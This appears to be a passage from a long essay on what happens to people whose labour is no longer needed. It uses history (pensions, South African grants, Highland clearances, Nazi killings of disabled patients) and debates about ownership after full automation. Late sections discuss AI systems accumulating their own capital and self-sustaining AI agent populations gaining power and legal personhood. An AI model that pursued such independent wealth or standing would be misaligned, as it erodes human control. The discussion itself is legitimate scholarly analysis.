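Tilly's bargain requires people to demand something in return for their taxes and the government to give it to them. Two experiments have tested whether people make that demand.

In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel (2020) studied Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where almost nobody paid property tax. The provincial government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods out of 356. In those neighbourhoods 11.6 per cent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 per cent in the rest. The collectors' visits also made people about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31 per cent. On average, people gave up about a day's household income to take part.

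Most people in the taxed neighbourhoods never paid, so being asked to pay seems to have been enough to get some of them involved. Residents also came to believe that the government had more money and a greater duty to provide services. This fits Tilly's account of how taxpayers begin to bargain. The experiment doesn't show that the government gave residents what they asked for.

For *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) ran a public information campaign and survey with more than 1,800 people in Blora, a district on Java, Indonesia. She led some people to think of the local budget as coming from their taxes and others to think of it as a windfall, such as money from natural resources. The people who thought about taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and act against politicians who misused it. But when she gave people in the windfall group better information about government spending,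 they became more willing to act too.

Both experiments support part of the usual explanation of why oil weakens democracy. Paler's second result suggests that publishing government accounts could be a remedy, and a government could still do this in an automated economy, whether or not it taxed wages. It would help only if people who read the accounts could still act on what they learned.

### After conscription ended

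People in Britain, the United States and Sweden kept the vote when conscription ended. If they held it in exchange for military service, they should have lost it. Britain first conscripted men for the army in 1916 and stopped after the First World War. In 1928, with no conscription in force, it gave women the vote on the same terms as men. It conscripted again from 1939 to 1960, and in 1969 it lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam, and kept it at 18 when it ended the draft in 1973. Sweden stopped conscription in 2010 and brought it back in 2017, and the right to vote did not change either time.

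Social spending did not shrink after conscription ended either. By OECD figures, Britain spent about a tenth of its national output on public social programmes in 1960 and about a fifth in 2019. American spending rose from about 13 per cent in 1980 to about 18 per cent in 2019. Much of the increase went on older populations and more expensive health care, so it doesn't prove that governments became more generous.

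Taxes on the rich did fall. Onorato and colleagues note that they had risen with the mass wars of the twentieth century. The top American income tax rate has since dropped from 70 per cent in 1980 to 37 per cent, and the top British rate on earnings from 83 per cent in 1979 to 45 per cent. Governments had other reasons for these cuts, including the ease of moving money abroad. Still, the timing fits the idea that the rich had accepted high taxes partly because poorer people were risking their lives.

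Defenders of the dependence premise have a good reply to the evidence on voting and welfare. Britain stopped needing conscripts in 1960, but it still needed nurses, miners and taxpayers. If any one of these needs is enough to protect people, ending conscription should have changed nothing, and the premise fits the evidence as well as its rivals do. The evidence refutes only the narrow claim that the vote depends on military service.

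The American South shows that rights can be taken away after they are granted. About 180,000 Black men fought for the Union in the Civil War, and their service was one of the main arguments for the constitutional amendment that gave Black men the vote in 1870. Southern states later took it away through violence, poll taxes, literacy tests and whites-only party primaries. According to the historian C. Vann Woodward, Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. The Supreme Court banned the white primary in 1944, when Black soldiers were again fighting for the country, but Congress did not protect the vote effectively until 1965.

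In this case, people did lose a right after the government's military need for them had passed. But the case also weakens the reply about nurses and miners, because southern landowners still needed Black workers to grow their cotton, and that need did not protect the workers' right to vote.

### Needed but not free to refuse

Slavery shows the same thing on a larger scale. As demand for cotton grew, the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. Planters gave them no rights, even though they depended on their labor enough to fight a war to keep them enslaved.

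Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, explain how need can make treatment worse. In an ordinary labour market, an employer has to offer a worker at least as much as she could get elsewhere. In their model he can also pay for force, which makes refusing worse for her. The least he has to offer is then

*u* − *g*,

where *u* is the value of her best alternative and *g* is how much worse his use of force makes it. If she could live at a value of 10 elsewhere and his guards make leaving 7 points worse, he has to offer her only 3.

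A shortage of workers can increase or reduce coercion. It raises the price of what workers produce, so an employer gains more from making them work hard and has reason to spend more on guards. But it also gives workers better alternatives, which raises the cost of making them work hard and encourages the employer to use less force.

Historians have long argued over how the Black Death affected serfdom. The plague killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century and made workers scarce everywhere. In much of western Europe serfdom then declined, while in much of eastern Europe lords tightened it over the following centuries. One common explanation is that western peasants could more easily escape to towns or to other lords. The model shows how both outcomes could follow from a shortage of workers, but not which force was stronger in each place.

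It also helps explain why conscripts might win concessions that slaves did not. An overseer could weigh the cotton a slave had picked by the end of the day and whip anyone who fell short. An officer has no similar way to measure a soldier's courage, so the soldier can hold back without being caught, which gives him a limited power to refuse.

Workers therefore have economic leverage only if someone needs their work and they can withhold it. Full automation would remove that need, so even workers who are free to strike would lose their leverage. The effect on people in forced labour is less clear. They have little leverage to lose, and owners who no longer profit from holding them might free them or might stop feeding them.

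## People without economic use: supported, evicted or killed

Rulers and owners have often had to decide what to do about people whose work they did not want. Rich democracies pay pensions to people who have stopped working. South Africa pays small grants to millions of people who can't find work. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted tenants to make room for sheep, and the Nazi government killed disabled patients. These cases test the safeguard premise, because these people could no longer rely on being needed. They also test the subsistence premise, because some of them starved and others lived comfortably.

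These groups were all useful in the everyday sense. Pensioners look after grandchildren, and the Highland tenants grew most of their own food. But they had little economic leverage, because nobody in power would have lost much if they had stopped doing this work.

### Pensioners in rich democracies

People over 65 in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich democracies, have an average income that is 87 per cent of the whole population's, according to the OECD's *Incomes of older people*. The figure is 95 per cent in the United States, 84 per cent in Britain and 68 per cent in South Korea. Public payments provide 56 per cent of older people's income. Work provides 27 per cent, including the earnings of younger relatives in the same household, so the average somewhat overstates how well people live without work. But people over 75, few of whom have jobs, still get 80 per cent of the whole population's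 average income.

The OECD's *Old age income poverty* puts 14.8 per cent of older people below the poverty line, compared with 11.5 per cent of the whole population. The line is relative, set at half the national median income, so people in a rich country can fall below it without going hungry.

The cost is large and growing. OECD governments spent 7.7 per cent of national output on old-age and survivors' pensions in 2019, up from about 6.5 per cent in 2000. If everyone of working age has a job and pays for pensions through a tax on wages, the necessary tax rate is

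*t* = *b* × *d*,

where *b* is the pension as a fraction of the average wage and *d* is the number of older people for each person of working age. The OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) gives 22 people over 65 for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2000, 33 in 2025 and a projected 52 in 2050. A pension of half the average wage would therefore have required a tax of 11 per cent in 2000. It would require 16.5 per cent now and 26 per cent in 2050.

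Pensioners' income relative to the rest of the population has risen by about 5 percentage points since 2000, even as their numbers grew. This suggests that taxpayers keep supporting older people when it becomes more expensive. But pensioners' relative income fell in some countries, by 9 points in Poland and 17 in Chile.

Older people's votes do not fully explain why states support them. Older people do vote more in some countries. In the American election of 2020, 76 per cent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 per cent of those under 25. But older South Koreans also vote in large numbers, and about 40 per cent of them are poor, largely because the country set up its national pension scheme only in 1988. Dictatorships also pay pensions. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2004), in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, compared countries with similar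 incomes and age structures and found that democracies did not spend a larger share of output on pensions.

Pensioners can also argue that they have paid for their pensions. This is a strong moral argument but often a weak legal one. Ephram Nestor paid into American Social Security for 19 years, but in 1956 the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s and stopped his pension. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension by five votes to four, because paying contributions had not given him a property right to the money. New Zealand pays its basic pension to long-term residents whether or not they ever had a job, so a pension system doesn't have to be justified by past contributions.

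Families provide another reason. Most taxpayers have parents, and a man who votes to cut pensions may have to pay his mother's rent. He also expects to grow old himself. This probably helps explain why people are kinder to pensioners than to other groups who don't work. In surveys from 23 countries, analysed in Wim van Oorschot's *Making the Difference in Social Europe* (2006), Europeans were most concerned about the living conditions of older people, followed by sick and disabled people, the unemployed and, last, immigrants. This order fits people's expectation that they will grow old but won't become immigrants, although it may also reflect their tendency to blame the unemployed for their situation.

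All these protections can fail at once if the government runs out of money. In 1996 the Russian government left many pensions unpaid for months, although pensioners could vote, had worked for decades and had working children. *The Health Implications of Social Security Failure* (Jensen and Richter, 2004) compared pensioners who went unpaid with those who still received their money. The unpaid households ate less and bought less medicine, and the men in them were about 5 per cent more likely to die in the next two years.

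### Grants without jobs in South Africa

South African employers have long had no jobs for a large part of the population. In the third quarter of 2026, 8.6 million people were unemployed, an official rate of 33.7 per cent, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). IT-Online's *Small increase in unemployment for Q3* (2026) gives a broader rate of 44 per cent, which mainly adds people who could work but have stopped looking. Polity's *Unemployment rate improves to 31.4%* (2026) reports that the share of unemployed people who had been out of work for a year or more rose from 67 per cent at the end of 2015 to 80 per cent at the end of 2025.

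The government gives these people some support. It expected to pay grants to about 26.5 million people in 2026/27, out of a population of roughly 63 million, according to GroundUp's *Budget 2026* (2026). The largest scheme is for children. Working-age adults with almost no income can apply for the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant, which the government created in May 2020, during the pandemic. *On the new politics of distribution* points out that most unemployed young men could not get a cash grant before then.

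The table compares the monthly payments in SAnews' *Social grants to increase* (2026) with the food poverty line of R868 in Stats SA's *National Poverty Lines* (2026). The line is the monthly cost of 2,100 kilocalories a day from foods that poorer households usually buy.

| Grant | Rand a month | Share of the food poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| Old age or disability | 2,400 | 276% |
| Child support | 580 | 67% |
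| SRD | 370 | 43% |

An adult who spent the whole SRD grant on these foods could buy about 900 kilocalories a day, so nobody can live on it for long without help. Most recipients live with others. If a grandmother on a pension lives with an unemployed son and two young grandchildren, their four grants come to R3,930, or R983 each. This is just enough for food but far below the R1,457 Stats SA sets for food and the most basic other needs. If the grandmother dies, the other three have R510 each.

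A pensioner told GroundUp that he supports his family on his grant because his children can't get jobs. The old-age grant therefore also feeds people who get much less from the state, and their families partly protect them by sharing it. Even so, many people don't have enough food. A national survey between 2021 and 2023 found that about 29 per cent of children under five were stunted, meaning too short for their age, usually because of long-term poor nutrition and illness.

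The SRD grant is also the least secure. In 2020 it was R350, or 58 per cent of that year's food poverty line, and it has since risen by only R20. The government stopped paying it in April 2021. That July, more than 350 people died in riots and looting, and later that month President Cyril Ramaphosa announced the grant's return. The timing fits the pattern in Oman, whose government became generous after an uprising, but Ramaphosa did not say that rioters had forced his decision, and South Africa was also in a new wave of the pandemic.

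Unemployed people have also used the courts. GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026), a news report from October, says the High Court ruled in January 2025 that several SRD rules were invalid, including the income limit and the size of the grant. The government appealed. If it loses, three million to 13 million more people could qualify, and the yearly cost could double to about R74 billion. The finance minister extended the grant by another year, to March 2028, without mentioning the president's promise to make it permanent.

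In *Give a Man a Fish* (2015), the anthropologist James Ferguson interprets grants like these more hopefully. He argues that where jobs are not coming back, training people for work leaves them unemployed. Southern African governments have instead begun to give people money without asking for work in return. Ferguson thinks this could lead people to see a grant as a *rightful share*, paid to them because they own part of the country's wealth. Like shareholders receiving a dividend, they would not have to be grateful for the money or prove that they deserve it.

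This idea would be valuable in an automated economy, because an owner's claim does not depend on their work being needed. But in his reply to reviewers in Antipode's *Book Review Symposium* (2017), Ferguson describes the rightful share as one of several views that people hold, and a politics built on it as "much more aspirational than actual." Existing grants go to citizens and some other residents who pass a means test, which makes them closer to assistance for the poor than to a dividend. One reviewer, Maliha Safri, warned that sellers could take the money back by raising prices.

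South Africa's own past shows what can happen to people with no job and no vote. In 1967 the apartheid government instructed officials to send Black people out of the cities to rural "homelands" if they were too old or ill to work, or if employers no longer wanted their labour. The Surplus People Project, a group of researchers and activists, estimated that the government forcibly moved 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1983, for this and other reasons. After 1994, when all adults could vote, the government spread grants across the country. But the vote does not fully explain state support, because the white government had paid small pensions to older Black people since 1944. It raised them to the level of white pensions in 1993, the year before the first free election, though by then its leaders knew the election was coming.

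### Tenants and sheep in the Highlands

Highland tenants lost their homes for a different reason. From the late eighteenth century, sheep farmers from the south offered their landlords higher rents. The tenants cost the landlords nothing to feed, and most of them paid rent, but the sheep farmers would pay more.

In an invented example, 50 families in a valley pay £3 a year each, and a sheep farmer offers £400 a year for the whole valley. The landlord would gain £250 a year by removing the families, even though they feed themselves and pay on time. They could keep the land only by offering £8 a year each, which they do not have. The horse's owner compared its earnings with its upkeep, but a Highland landlord compared two rents, so it did not help the tenants that they cost him nothing to keep.

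The best-known clearances took place on the Sutherland estate in the far north. The historian T. M. Devine estimates that between 1807 and 1821 its managers moved 6,000 to 10,000 people from inland valleys to the coast, where they were to fish and farm tiny plots. In 1814 one of the managers, Patrick Sellar, had houses in Strathnaver burned to stop the tenants returning. Witnesses said that an old woman, Margaret Mackay, died days after men carried her from a burning house. Sellar stood trial in 1816 for culpable homicide and fire-raising, and a jury of mostly landowners and merchants acquitted him.

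Most people survived their eviction. Sutherland's population hardly changed, from 23,629 in 1811 to 23,840 in 1821, while thousands of people there were losing their farms. Historians have no reliable total for deaths caused by the clearances, or for evictions across the Highlands. Hunger, disease and unsafe ships killed some people later, but landlords wanted their tenants off the land and generally did not care whether they survived elsewhere.

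For a time many landlords wanted to keep people nearby. On the western coasts and islands they needed thousands of workers to gather seaweed and burn it to produce *kelp*, an ash used to make soap and glass. They feared losing these workers to America and supported the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which set standards for emigrant ships and made the voyage much more expensive. After the Napoleonic Wars, cheaper imports and new ways of making alkali ruined the kelp trade. Landlords who had tried to stop emigration came to see the same people as surplus, and some paid to ship them abroad.

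The change became more dangerous when blight destroyed the potato crop in 1846. In *The Great Highland Famine* (1988), Devine finds that deaths rose in some districts but that the Highlands avoided a disaster on the scale of Ireland's, where about a million people died. Charities, the government and some landlords provided food, and many Highlanders found seasonal work in the Lowlands. Far fewer people were at risk than in Ireland, which also made relief easier. Over the next decade landlords helped about 11,000 people emigrate, mostly to Canada. Some went willingly, but others had to choose between emigrating and being evicted. The western Highlands and islands lost about a third of their population between 1841 and 1861.

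Few of the tenants had legal means of resisting. Many believed that their families had an inherited right to stay on clan land, but Scottish courts recognised only leases, and landlords could evict most tenants with a year's notice or less. Before 1832, only about 4,500 people in Scotland could vote in county and town elections to Parliament. Clan chiefs had once needed fighting men, but rent mattered more to them after the government crushed the Jacobite rising of 1745–46 and took away the chiefs' military power.

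The remaining small tenants, called crofters, won protection in the 1880s after they refused to pay rent and fought with police. Parliament gave many of them the vote in 1884, and in 1885 they helped elect several MPs who had promised to defend them. The Crofters Holdings Act of 1886 then gave them secure tenancies and fair rents. By then they had gained political influence and allies in the cities, but their farms were no more profitable than before. They kept land that landlords could have used for sheep or deer.

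### People whose land is wanted

In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), the historian Patrick Wolfe argues that colonisers treated people very differently depending on whether they wanted their labour or their land. He compares enslaved Black Americans with Native Americans. An enslaved woman's children added to her owner's wealth, so American law counted anyone with a Black ancestor as Black. More Native Americans meant more people with a claim to land that settlers wanted, so officials tended to define them narrowly, and someone with too many white ancestors could stop counting as one. Wolfe calls this the elimination of the native, a term that covers expulsion and forced assimilation as well as killing.

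The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and in 1832 they won a case against Georgia in the Supreme Court. President Andrew Jackson did not enforce the ruling. In 1838 soldiers rounded up about 16,000 Cherokee and sent them west, and a common estimate is that 4,000 died in the camps and on the journey. Their legal rights did not protect them because the people who controlled the soldiers wanted their land.

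Wolfe's distinction between wanting people's labour and wanting their land fits the kelp coasts well, though he was writing about settler colonies. Landlords held on to their tenants while they wanted labour and pushed them out when they wanted only the land. The distinction also helps explain why losing one's economic use is risky. Being wanted for labour did not protect enslaved people from violence, but it gave their owners a reason to keep them alive. When a group's labour has no value but its land does, those who want the land no longer have that reason to keep the group alive.

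Tania Li, an anthropologist who studies rural Indonesia, describes how this can happen without soldiers or landlords. *To Make Live or Let Die?* (2010) describes rural people in Asia who lose their land to plantations, mines or forest reserves when no employer needs them. Older theories treated such people as a reserve of labour that factories would eventually employ. Li argues that many of them are not needed even as a reserve, and that they often die slowly from poor food and untreated illness. She contrasts this with places such as the Indian state of Kerala, where political movements won land reform and better public services for poor people.

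Ferguson uses her account in his book, as Devpolicy's *Social welfare schemes* (2015) notes. *Beyond the "Proper Job"* (Ferguson and Li, 2018) rejects the assumption that people who leave farming will normally move into steady paid work. Their argument is about the present economy, so it doesn't depend on forecasts about AI. They also show that people can live for decades without a proper job by combining odd jobs, help from relatives and state payments.

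### The killing of disabled patients

In October 1939, Adolf Hitler signed a letter authorising doctors to kill patients they judged incurable, and backdated it to 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland. Officials in Berlin ran the main programme, later known as T4 after their address, Tiergartenstrasse 4. Between January 1940 and August 1941, the programme gassed 70,273 patients at six killing centres. Other staff killed disabled children in hospital wards. Historians estimate that about 200,000 to 300,000 people had been killed by 1945, depending partly on which occupied territories they include.

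Cost played a real part. In 1920, the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche argued for killing some incurable patients, and Hoche complained about the money and staff these patients used. Nazi posters stated how much a disabled person would cost Germans over a lifetime. T4's statisticians estimated that the killings would save 885,439,800 Reichsmarks over ten years, or exactly 3.50 marks a day per victim, counting 360 days a year.

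Asylum staff also had to report how well each patient worked. Maike Rotzoll, Gerrit Hohendorf and other historians and doctors studied a sample of about 3,000 victims' files and found that work performance was the most important factor separating patients whom T4 killed from those who survived. This is the strongest evidence from the four cases that people can die because others consider them unproductive.

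But saving money can't have been the whole reason. The claimed savings came to about 89 million marks a year, when Germany was spending more than 50 billion a year on its armed forces. The government also began treating disabled people as a racial danger long before the war. Under a 1933 law, doctors sterilised about 400,000 people, many of whom had jobs. And T4 had Jewish patients killed whether or not they could work, which a concern for cost alone would not explain.

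The war made it easier to kill disabled patients, who produced little, and gave the authorities further motives to do so. Hitler had reportedly said in 1935 that he would wait for a war to begin the killing, because he expected less resistance from the churches then. In the autumn of 1939, SS units shot thousands of patients in Pomerania and occupied Poland, partly to free the asylums for soldiers and ethnic German settlers. Later in the war, officials wanted the patients' beds for people injured in air raids.

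Families could offer some protection. Staff had to record on the T4 registration form whether a patient had regular visitors, because relatives might ask awkward questions. Killing the patients was still murder under German law, since Hitler's letter authorising the killings was not a statute. A judge named Lothar Kreyssig tried to have one of the programme's heads prosecuted, but the Ministry of Justice forced Kreyssig into retirement.

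Protests grew as families received false death certificates, some of which listed appendicitis as the cause of death for people who no longer had an appendix. On 3 August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, denounced the killings in a sermon. He warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, it could one day kill wounded soldiers and anyone who grew old. His warning relied on people's expectation that they would grow old, which also helps protect pensioners. On 24 August Hitler ordered an end to the gassing of adult patients.

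Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed. The programme had roughly reached its planners' target of 70,000, and the SS soon used the programme's staff to build and run death camps in Poland. But Nazi leaders took the protests seriously. Joseph Goebbels reportedly advised against punishing Galen, warning that the government would lose the support of Münster, and perhaps all of Westphalia, for the rest of the war.

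Doctors and nurses kept killing patients less visibly, with overdoses and starvation diets, and the killing of children had never stopped. The protests may have saved some patients and delayed the deaths of others, but they did not restore patients' legal protection.

Patients in asylums had also starved without any plan to kill them. About 70,000 more patients than usual died in German asylums during the First World War, mostly because their rations were too small. In France, about 45,000 died in this way between 1940 and 1944. Most historians of the French asylums do not think the government intended these deaths. Locked-up patients could not buy extra food illegally or get it from relatives in the countryside, as people outside could. A shortage and a lack of anyone to speak up for a group can therefore be enough to push it below subsistence in a rich country, even without hatred.

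### Differences between the groups

| | Pensioners | Unemployed South Africans | Highland tenants before 1886 | Disabled patients under the Nazis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Yes, and they use it | Yes, since 1994 | Almost none | No free elections for anyone |
| Legal standing | Strong, though governments can change pensions | A constitutional right to social assistance | Weak rights against eviction | Murder remained illegal, but courts did not enforce the law |
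| Ties to people in power | Parents of voters and officials | Relatives and trade unions | Old clan loyalties, which landlords increasingly ignored | Families and churches, but officials hid the killings |
| Cost to others | High | Less than 4% of output for all grants | Little, except during famine | Small, though propaganda exaggerated it |
| Others wanted what they occupied | Rarely | Rarely since apartheid | Yes, the land | Sometimes, the buildings and beds |
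| Outcome | Near-average incomes | Survival, often with hunger | Eviction and emigration | Mass murder |

Four hand-picked cases can't show how much each feature matters, especially since the groups differ in several ways at once. But the row on cost rules out the simple theory that groups are treated worse the more they cost to support. Pensioners are by far the most expensive group and live best, while Highland tenants cost their landlords almost nothing and lost their homes. People with power have often been willing to pay for others they regard as their own, but much less willing to give up land they could use more profitably.

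Comparisons within each country are more informative, because fewer things differ. Crofters gained secure homes after they got votes and allies, although their work was worth no more than before. Unemployed South Africans get less than a sixth of what pensioners get, although both can vote. One difference is that taxpayers expect to grow old, but many don't expect to lose their jobs. In Germany, patients who worked well had a better chance of surviving, but only if they were not Jewish. Being economically useful protected people there only if the government accepted them as members of the nation.

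On this evidence, the safeguard premise is false as a general rule, since votes, courts, family ties and unrest have protected many people without economic use. The cases also show that each of these safeguards can fail. The German and French asylums give some support to the subsistence premise, but in the other cases most people survived. Some of them survived because they could emigrate or find other work, and full automation would eliminate the other work.

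### What people would keep after full automation

At the start of a fully automated economy, people would share several features with the protected groups. Citizens of democracies would still have votes and legal rights. Presidents and machine owners would have parents, children and friends among the people whose work had lost its value. Almost everyone would be without economic use, so nobody could easily treat the unemployed as a separate, lazy minority. They would be a majority of voters, whereas the patients the Nazis killed were less than 1 per cent of the German population.

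Other features would weaken with time. Today's workers could say that they had paid taxes for years, but their grandchildren could not. If a few owners of machines paid all the taxes and were sure of their own wealth, a government could not persuade them to support others by pointing out that they too would grow old. People would also still occupy land and use energy that machines could use. The Highland case shows the danger, because tenants who fed themselves were safe only until somebody offered more for their land.

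The strongest objection to all these comparisons is that the unneeded group always lived beside people whose work and taxes the authorities did need. Those people could use their leverage on the group's behalf. In late 1995 French transport workers stopped most trains for about three weeks, and the government withdrew its plan to cut their future pensions. South Africa's largest trade union federation marched to Parliament in October 2026 to ask, among other things, for the SRD grant to keep up with prices. Goebbels worried about Münster because its people made things for the war and sent their sons to fight.

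A defender of the safeguard premise can argue that pensioners and unemployed South Africans depended on other people's economic leverage for protection. If machines did all the work, nobody would have that leverage.

This objection is serious, but it does not apply equally to every safeguard. South African judges ruled for the unemployed, who could not threaten to strike, and families share food even with members who have no leverage over them. Full automation would also remove one reason why governments limit what they pay. In the pension formula, workers' wages fund the support for older people, so the tax on workers rises with the number of pensioners. If machines produced everything, the cost of a larger grant would fall on whoever owned the machines and would not reduce any worker's pay.

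## Owners of wealth in an automated economy

People who owned the machines would not need a grant. Landlords who live on rent and retired people who live on dividends already do without wages, and many live very well. If everyone could live like this after full automation, the income premise would be false.

### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson makes this case against the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment*. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

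1. People stop earning wages.
2. Some people still own capital, such as shares and machines, which brings them a large income.
3. AI can invest that income for them, so they need no special skill to keep up.
4. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to its human owners.
5. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly build more computers. Human income from capital would still be far larger.
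6. If AI systems earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

The fifth step puts the machine in the horse's position. If an AI accountant costs $1 an hour to run and charges $5, other companies will run copies of it until the price falls close to $1. The accountant then has nothing left to save, and the gain goes to its customers and owners.

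Davidson admits that the second step may cover only "a small fraction" of humans, and he expects wealth to become very concentrated. A small fraction is enough for his argument against the claim that all humans would lose economic power. But the income premise is about everyone who loses a wage, so whether it holds depends on how many of them own assets and on whether governments take the sixth step.

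Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that people can own money in name while having little say over it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in His Majesty's name, but the King can no longer decide how to spend it.

### Who owns the shares

Most people own very little that would gain from automation. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives figures for American households in 2023. The calculation in the last column of the table is not from the essay, and assumes that output per person grows a hundredfold and that all of it goes to shareholders in the same proportions as today.

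| Americans by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock | Average income, if today's average is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 5,400 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 430 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 15 |
| Poorest half | 1% | 2 |

Even the poorest half would on average have twice today's average income. But 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and people without shares would gain nothing directly from even a hundredfold rise in share values. About a quarter had no wealth or owed more than they owned. Many others own mainly a house, which Trammell and Patel consider one of the worst assets to hold, because an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy.

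Small investors also can't buy into many of the fastest-growing companies. Private companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that an ordinary person who expected AI to be the next big thing had no direct way to invest in Anthropic or xAI, and that nobody had planned this. A company can later sell shares to the public, but by then its early investors may have made most of the gains. This barrier favours rich people over poor ones, but it gives AI systems no advantage over people, since the law would presumably keep most AI systems out too.

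The outlook is worse in countries that have few shareholders and no large AI companies. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines and pairing them with underused workers. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when machines no longer need workers. Natural resources offer limited help, because they bring in only about 5 per cent of the world's income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

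### Can owners keep their share?

Owning shares might not protect people's economic position. Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that humans would lose their dominant position in a fast-growing AI economy even if they owned all of it at the start. Most growth in an economic revolution comes from new kinds of business, which existing investors struggle to find and value. Founders and managers know more about these businesses than investors do, so they keep part of the gains and most of the day-to-day control. If some founders and managers are AI systems with their own money, they can reinvest it.

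Small losses then compound. If human owners lose 1 per cent of their share each time a new generation of businesses replaces the old one, they have 37 per cent of their original share left after 100 generations. Beren guesses that existing owners capture less than half of the new value. If they lost half of their share each time, they would have less than 1 per cent of it left after seven generations.

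A smaller share of a larger economy can still be worth more, so owners would become poorer only if their share shrank faster than the economy grew. Beren accepts something close to this, and thinks almost all humans might live in great abundance while their share falls towards zero. The essay therefore supports the claim that humans would be disempowered in relative terms, but it supports the income premise only for people who start with nothing.

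The leak also requires AI systems that keep money for themselves. A LessWrong commenter on Beren's essay *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argued that reliably obedient AI would stop the leak. Owners of capital would then be like an aristocrat who owned a tenth of the country's capital and also had a tenth of its industrialists and workers devoted to making him richer. Beren sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AI agents, and wants humanity to prevent populations of them that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. Robert Wiblin suggested to Duvenaud, who agreed, that such a ban would not last because the most productive and persuasive beings in society would eventually win legal personhood.

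### The English landed aristocracy

Beren's main historical precedent is the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocracy owned most of the capital and controlled Parliament, but still lost its dominance to people who had started with much less.

In the 1870s, about 7,000 families owned roughly four-fifths of the land in the British Isles, and landowners still made up about half of Britain's richest men. Then railways and steamships brought in cheap American grain. The price of British wheat fell from about 57 shillings a quarter in 1877 to 23 in 1894, and farm rents in England fell by about a quarter on average. Landowners lost political power too. From 1911 the House of Lords could no longer veto most laws. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 80 per cent in 1949.

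Many landed families sold land or pulled down houses they could no longer afford. Others had coal under their fields, shares in railways or, like the Grosvenors, farmland that became the richest part of London. The writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30 per cent of England.

Duvenaud fears that humans, as the nominal owners of a machine economy they neither ran nor understood, would be in a similar position to the aristocrats. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they missed most of the new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms" while the country became much richer.

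On a reassuring reading, aristocrats who missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution still had plenty to eat. Beren adds that their descendants are probably no worse off than if it had never happened, because a minor rich person today has better medicine and travel than a powerful lord had then. Beren's point about comfort is compatible with Duvenaud's account, which mainly describes a loss of position.

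The aristocrats' experience also doesn't show whether owners can be priced out of necessities, because the cheap grain that reduced their rents also made bread cheaper. A landlord whose rents fell by 25 per cent while wheat fell by 60 per cent could buy almost twice as much wheat as before. In the feared AI economy, by contrast, owners' incomes would fall behind while food became more expensive.

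Some of the LessWrong commenters drew the opposite conclusion from the precedent, because the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the survivors. They have a point, because landlords who lost their land fared differently in Ireland and Russia. From 1903 the British government lent Irish tenants the full price of their farms and paid landlords a bonus for selling. In 1917 the Bolsheviks abolished Russian landlords' property without compensation, and many nobles fled or died in the years that followed.

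### Losing savings when work has gone

Kulveit similarly argued that property rights in general depend on state enforcement, although Americans and Britons tend to think of them as very stable. If people lived only from property, they would rely on the state even more. Davidson asked why, since property already depends on the state completely.

People with jobs can recover from losing their savings. A 40-year-old nurse who loses hers in a fraud still has her salary and 25 years to save again, but a retired nurse of 80 who loses her pension can't go back to work. As Duvenaud points out, full automation would put everyone in the older nurse's position, because people with no labour to sell would have no obvious way to rebuild their savings.

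Inflation wiped out the savings of many older Germans after the First World War. Before the war, someone with 50,000 marks in government bonds could live on about 2,000 marks a year in interest, more than most workers earned. By November 1923, a loaf of bread cost about 200 billion marks, and the bonds were worthless. Younger people could still earn wages, but many older savers sold their furniture and applied for relief, and the government set up a special scheme for them that year. A 1925 law restored a quarter of the value of most mortgages but as little as 2.5 per cent of the value of government bonds.

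These savers had votes and public sympathy but still lost most of what they owned, because the government had financed a war with debt it could not repay. Most of them survived on relief and help from relatives, so their losses support the income premise more than the subsistence premise. People who owned land or factories did much better, which suggests that owners in an automated economy would be safer holding land and machines than promises of money.

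### Proposals to give everyone an income

The income premise fails if governments pay people enough. Several recent proposals call for such payments, and whether they would be enough depends heavily on economic growth.

- **Shares for children.** A law of July 2025 gives every American child born between 2025 and 2028 an account with $1,000 in stock-market funds. At 7 per cent a year after inflation, it would grow to about $3,400 by the age of 18. A payout of 4 per cent would then be $135 a year.
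- **A token tax.** In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that governments might take about 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models. If that revenue came to half of today's American output of about $30 trillion, the tax would raise about $1,300 a year for each American.
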